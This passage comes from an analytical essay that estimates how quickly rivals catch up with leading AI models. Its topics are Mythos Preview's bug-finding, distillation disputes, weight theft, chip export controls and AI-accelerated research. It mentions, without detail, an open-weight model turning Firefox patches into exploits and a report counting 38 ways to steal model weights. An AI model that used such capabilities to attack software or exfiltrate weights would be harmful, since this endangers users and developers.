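On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and organizations access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The programme's value depended on how long attackers would take to catch up.

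Anthropic's first forecast, quoted in Willison (2026), was too vague to score: "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". When it later expanded the programme, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months. In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up in bug finding in "something like six months" (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

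With the usual lag of four to seven months after the announcement, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, which is close to Stamos's estimate. But Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead. Epoch AI estimated from its index of cyber ability that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and that GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was two to three months ahead. If closed models otherwise kept to the trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's level in November 2026, and open-weight models six or seven months behind the trend would reach it in May or June 2027.

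Both calculations are reasonable, but they rest on different assumptions about whether followers copy a sudden jump as quickly as they copy ordinary progress. The British institute warned that its figure of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of April.

Stamos's six months ended in early October. His prediction was wrong if taken literally, since Epoch AI reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber work, was still six to seven months behind the closed models. He may have meant only that open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which is harder to check because it depends on the date from which the lag is counted. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, and counting back from then puts it level with closed models from February or earlier, before Mythos Preview existed. If the lag is counted from Epoch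 AI's report instead, GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from between mid-March and mid-April, which could include Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, is another candidate. Its overall score was higher than that of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top public model in June, but an overall score does not show how well a model finds bugs. If it did match Mythos Preview, it took 211 days to do so, and Stamos's duration ratio is about 1.15, which would make his forecast one of the most accurate in the record. If no open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview yet, the ratio is already above 1.3.

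Stamos was mainly worried that criminals would use open-weight models to find and exploit bugs cheaply. That worry was justified even without open-weight models matching the leading ones. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. However, developers had already found those bugs and the fixes showed the model where to look, which made the task easier than finding new bugs.

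It is too early to score Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months, because the company made it after 7 April 2026 and the 12 months will not end before April 2027. The forecast is also vague, since "many" could mean three companies or ten and "Mythos-class" has no fixed definition. If GPT-5.5 counts as Mythos-class, one rival took only 16 days to catch up, though Epoch AI's index suggests that GPT-5.5 was not quite as good as Mythos.

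Anthropic had reason to make its warning sound urgent because it was asking other organizations to join the programme. Platformer mentions the common complaint that such warnings are also marketing. But unlike Groves, Anthropic did not expect its lead to last long.

### Models that the companies have not released

Raschka made his count because of "today's cryptography announcements", which he didn't specify. The most likely candidate is a joint statement by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large American companies, reported on 3 December, that urged everyone to adopt newer forms of encryption. It supported a call the National Security Agency (NSA) had made the day before. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency acted after AI companies privately told it about discoveries that put existing systems at risk. The agency didn't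 name the companies or the ciphers.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had made the discoveries. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest American standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

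Anthropic also published a separate result on 30 November. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found a new theoretical attack on two of the newest cryptographic standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack would take far more computing than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

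Some outsiders had guessed that the companies were hiding such results. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", some of which would break ciphers in current use. He was right that they had unpublished discoveries, but while they have disclosed weaknesses, they have not disclosed a practical break.

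None of this work appears in a public comparison of models, so the true lead is longer than such comparisons show. Raschka's count begins when a closed model becomes publicly available, but its developer has been able to use it since before then. Open-weight developers also have their models for a while before publishing them, which works in the other direction:

true lead = public lag + leader's time before release − follower's time before release

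Suppose a company uses a model privately for four months before releasing it. Three months after that release, a follower publishes a matching model that it has had for one month. The public lag is three months, but the true lead is six. Outsiders seldom know how long either company had its model before release. The events of 2026 suggest that the leader often waits longer, since leading companies have held back models because of their capabilities, while a developer that plans to give its weights away has less reason to wait.

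Mythos Preview gives some idea of the size of the error. Anthropic's partners were using it on 7 April, but the company's top public model that summer, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. If the two were about equally capable, measuring the lead from public release dates would put its start 63 days late. The full error would be larger, because Anthropic's own staff must have had Mythos Preview for some time before April.

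ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that, because of the discoveries in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The new deadline is less than seven months from the announcement, about as long as the higher estimates of how far open-weight models are behind in cyber ability.

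## How the causes of catching up apply to AI

How hard the rival tried explained the length of earlier leads better than any other factor, and China is trying hard to catch up in AI. In 2017 its government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and several Chinese companies now train large models. A lead of 33 years, like the one in stealth, is therefore very unlikely. But effort alone doesn't explain why the followers are only months behind, since even Stalin's all-out bomb programme took four years. An AI company has less to build once it knows how something works, and it can learn much of that from products the leaders sell.

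### Stolen weights

Klaus Fuchs told the Soviets how the plutonium bomb worked, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who copies the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time) has the finished product and doesn't have to repeat any of the training, though running the model requires expensive servers. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

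Model weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. The leak was easy because Meta had already sent the files to many people.

The best-documented thefts from leading companies involved information about AI systems, not the models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and copied discussions of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

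*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American think tank RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and concludes that keeping out the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Anthropic's 2025 security standard for its strongest models explicitly didn't cover state programmes that targeted the company in particular, so Anthropic probably couldn't have stopped such an attack.

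If followers stay as close as they are now, a Chinese company that stole a leading public model could otherwise expect to match it in roughly four to seven months, so the theft would save less time than the one to three years that espionage probably saved the Soviet bomb project. The company also wouldn't learn from the model's weights how the leader trained it, so it would fall behind again when the leader's next model came out. Stealing a model that its developer had kept private for months would save more time.

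### Distillation

A follower can also learn from a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems. In distillation, a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. Anthropic wrote in a letter that distillation was helping China reach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

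On 8 September, the NSA and other US agencies joined in, issuing an advisory that named six Chinese companies. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that the agencies also alleged that the Chinese government may have known.

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless the next day. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and that Washington wants a monopoly on computing power (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate in general. But Anthropic complained about false accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's reply doesn't address.

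The accusations also don't establish how much distillation helps. Anthropic says competitors can gain abilities in "a fraction of the time" but doesn't specify the fraction. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the government nor the company measured distillation's role in China's AI industry.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba in two ways. The model solved 47 percent of the questions from a hard American mathematics competition after practising on problems by trial and error, and 73 percent after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges is 20 times that number, so the alleged campaigns were large enough to matter. But DeepSeek had full access to R1, its own model, and was using it to train a much smaller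 one, so a company trying to build a frontier model would probably gain less.

Distillation is also mainly a way to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for companies with less computing power to compete: they can improve their own algorithms and data faster, replicate the leaders' innovations, or use the leaders' models, as distillation does. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders.

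Britain could stop selling jet engines after 55 without losing much. An AI company that stopped selling access to its models would lose its income, so it can only try to exclude customers it suspects or withhold its best model.

### Chips compared with uranium

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, which gives it an even stronger hold on chipmaking than the Americans and British had on uranium in the 1940s. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling them to China. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips.

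A shortage of chips can hold a follower back for longer than a shortage of uranium could. A country needs a fixed amount of uranium to make its first bomb, and once the Soviets had it, the shortage mattered much less. The number of chips a company needs to catch up keeps rising, because the leader uses more every year. But chips are easier to get than uranium was. A Chinese company can use the internet to rent chips in another country, and smugglers can carry them in a suitcase.

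Some early estimates of how far China would lag under the controls were too high. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead in AI. That November he admitted that he had expected the chip restrictions to hold China back. In December DeepSeek released V3, which by the company's own tests was about as good as GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model in May. If Schmidt meant the time China would need to match the American models of that month, the duration ratio is between 0.2 and 0.3, close to the CIA's 0.23 for the Soviet atomic bomb. But OpenAI had released a better model in September, so DeepSeek still had not caught up with the leader.

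The forecasts also assumed export controls, but the controls kept changing. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The US government banned its export to China a year after those rules. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Nobody has yet seen what strict and stable controls would do.

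The export control on chipmaking machines has probably held better. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. A year later, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

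Fouquet was estimating how many years China is behind, so the report is consistent with his estimate, even though it seems at first to show that he was wrong by a factor of two or more. Chips made with ASML's EUV machines first went on sale in 2019, so a Chinese EUV chip in 2030 would be 11 years behind, within his range. ASML itself took about 18 years to get from a prototype to chips on sale.

### Whether cheaper training weakens the control

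DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. Many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that V3 roughly fit the usual trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given ability fell about fourfold a year, and said companies spent the savings on better models. Amodei was arguing for stricter controls on his competitors, but his estimate can be used to check the argument.

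Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and both use equally efficient methods. The follower can match today's leading model when the cost has fallen tenfold. At a fourfold fall each year, that takes

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months.

If the follower also tripled its computing power every year, it would need about 11 months. Both figures are longer than most lags measured in 2026, so the leading Chinese companies either have more than a tenth of the leader's computing power or gain more than efficiency alone would give them, through better methods of their own, copying or distillation.

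Falling costs thus defeat a control meant to permanently deny a rival a particular ability, but they do much less against one meant to keep the rival behind the leader, because the leader's costs fall too. Epoch AI similarly argues that an improvement in efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps companies with few chips more than those with many. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not think efficiency had solved his problem. He told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

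### What the companies publish and whom they hire

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. The leading American companies have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and amount of computing used out of its technical report, partly because of competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months, about as long as the lead such a paper might protect.

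METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a more recent example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

Secrecy about methods has not always lasted. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and published a paper explaining how the model was trained. OpenAI's release was a proof of feasibility, since it showed competitors that this kind of training was worth the money. Cloutier and colleagues conclude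 from such cases that "nothing stays secret forever", especially with distillation. The same is true of the atomic bomb, so it is more useful to ask how many months a secret delays competitors.

Researchers who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. California, where most of the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. This probably helps keep the American companies close in capability.

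Some researchers have also moved to China. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent later that year. But China does not depend on them. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever been at an American institution. The Soviet bomb project likewise had physicists who were already good enough to use the research they could read or steal.

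### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect longer leads in AI is that a model can write code and run experiments for the people building its successor. A company with the best model might therefore improve faster than its rivals and pull further ahead. The earlier cases have no close parallel to this, since an atomic bomb, for example, did not help anyone design the next one.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years before October 2025. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train the models. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent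 of the current speed-up.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a fall to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. The speed-up may also not apply to messier work that is hard to grade. Still, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

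Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the acceleration could reinforce itself (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She reasons that AI must already be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing for their experiments. If computing matters as much as labour, labour must have grown by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, she estimates about ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally reported about 12 times.

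Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less than half the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will buy more computing to test them, and that computing then causes part of the progress. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which progress in methods is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With these weights, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if the company also doubles its compute.

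The same formula suggests that chip controls could lengthen a lead. A follower with equally good AI researchers but a tenth of the research compute would improve its methods only about 35 percent as fast. Running those AI researchers also takes chips, which would slow the follower further. But the formula only covers discovering new methods, and a follower can copy many of the leader's methods instead.

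### When followers get the same tools

The obvious objection is that followers will soon have AI that is equally good at research. If a Chinese company's models are four months behind the leader's, it will have a model as good as the one that sped up the leader's research within about four months. It may even benefit immediately if it can use the leader's public models.

Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's pace doubles. The table shows the gap in ability a year later, measured in months of progress at the leader's original pace.

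| Follower's pace | Lag after a year | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 8 months | 16 months of old progress |
| Doubles 4 months later | 4 months | 8 months of old progress |
| Doubles at once | 2 months | 4 months of old progress |

If the follower gets the same speed-up four months late, it stays four months behind, but the gap in ability doubles. If the leader keeps accelerating and the follower repeats each step four months later, the gap keeps growing. A four-month lead could then represent a much larger difference in ability than it did in 2025.

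The measured lag has not grown so far. It was about three months on general indexes of ability in both October 2025 and early December 2026. If followers had kept their old pace while the leader doubled its own, the lag should have risen to about eight months. This suggests followers sped up too, though the two three-month figures come from different indexes.

However, these figures cover only public models. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only when the companies' unreleased models are counted. He also says that the companies run their models with vastly more computing power than their customers can. The best tools may increasingly stay inside the companies, and followers can't distil models that aren't sold. According to *AI Isn’t Just Improving*, 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger expected companies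 or governments to keep the most advanced systems for coding and AI research for their own use.

Public models also show some signs of a widening gap. In September ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. Three months later the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Why are American models ahead again?), observed that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12th with 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. He suspects that AI-accelerated research and American efforts to prevent distillation are part of the reason.

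However, the index had changed at the end of October to include harder and less public tests. Kimi had ranked fourth on the previous version, so the change of tests caused much of its fall. 祁 thinks the new version is better because it measures long, difficult work. If he is right, the gap may have already existed without showing up in the older version.

Experts disagree about how far the acceleration will go. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", but some participants saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's later findings favour the first view, at least on the pace of progress at one company.

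A lead in AI could also compound in the wider economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* distinguishes between matching a rival's models and matching the economic benefits it gets from them. A country that used better AI for a few months to build more chips and power plants might keep some of that advantage after its rival had matched the model. For the advantage to last, the early gains would have to outweigh the kind of imitation that eroded Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors.

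Faster research can also help followers match a particular model sooner while delaying the date when they match the best one. Companies repairing their software need to know when attackers will have a model as good as Mythos Preview, and that date comes sooner if followers also speed up. A government that wants to stay ahead needs to know when a rival will match the best model in existence, released or not. That date can move later because, by the time a follower matches Mythos Preview, Anthropic will have had many months to use it in building something better.
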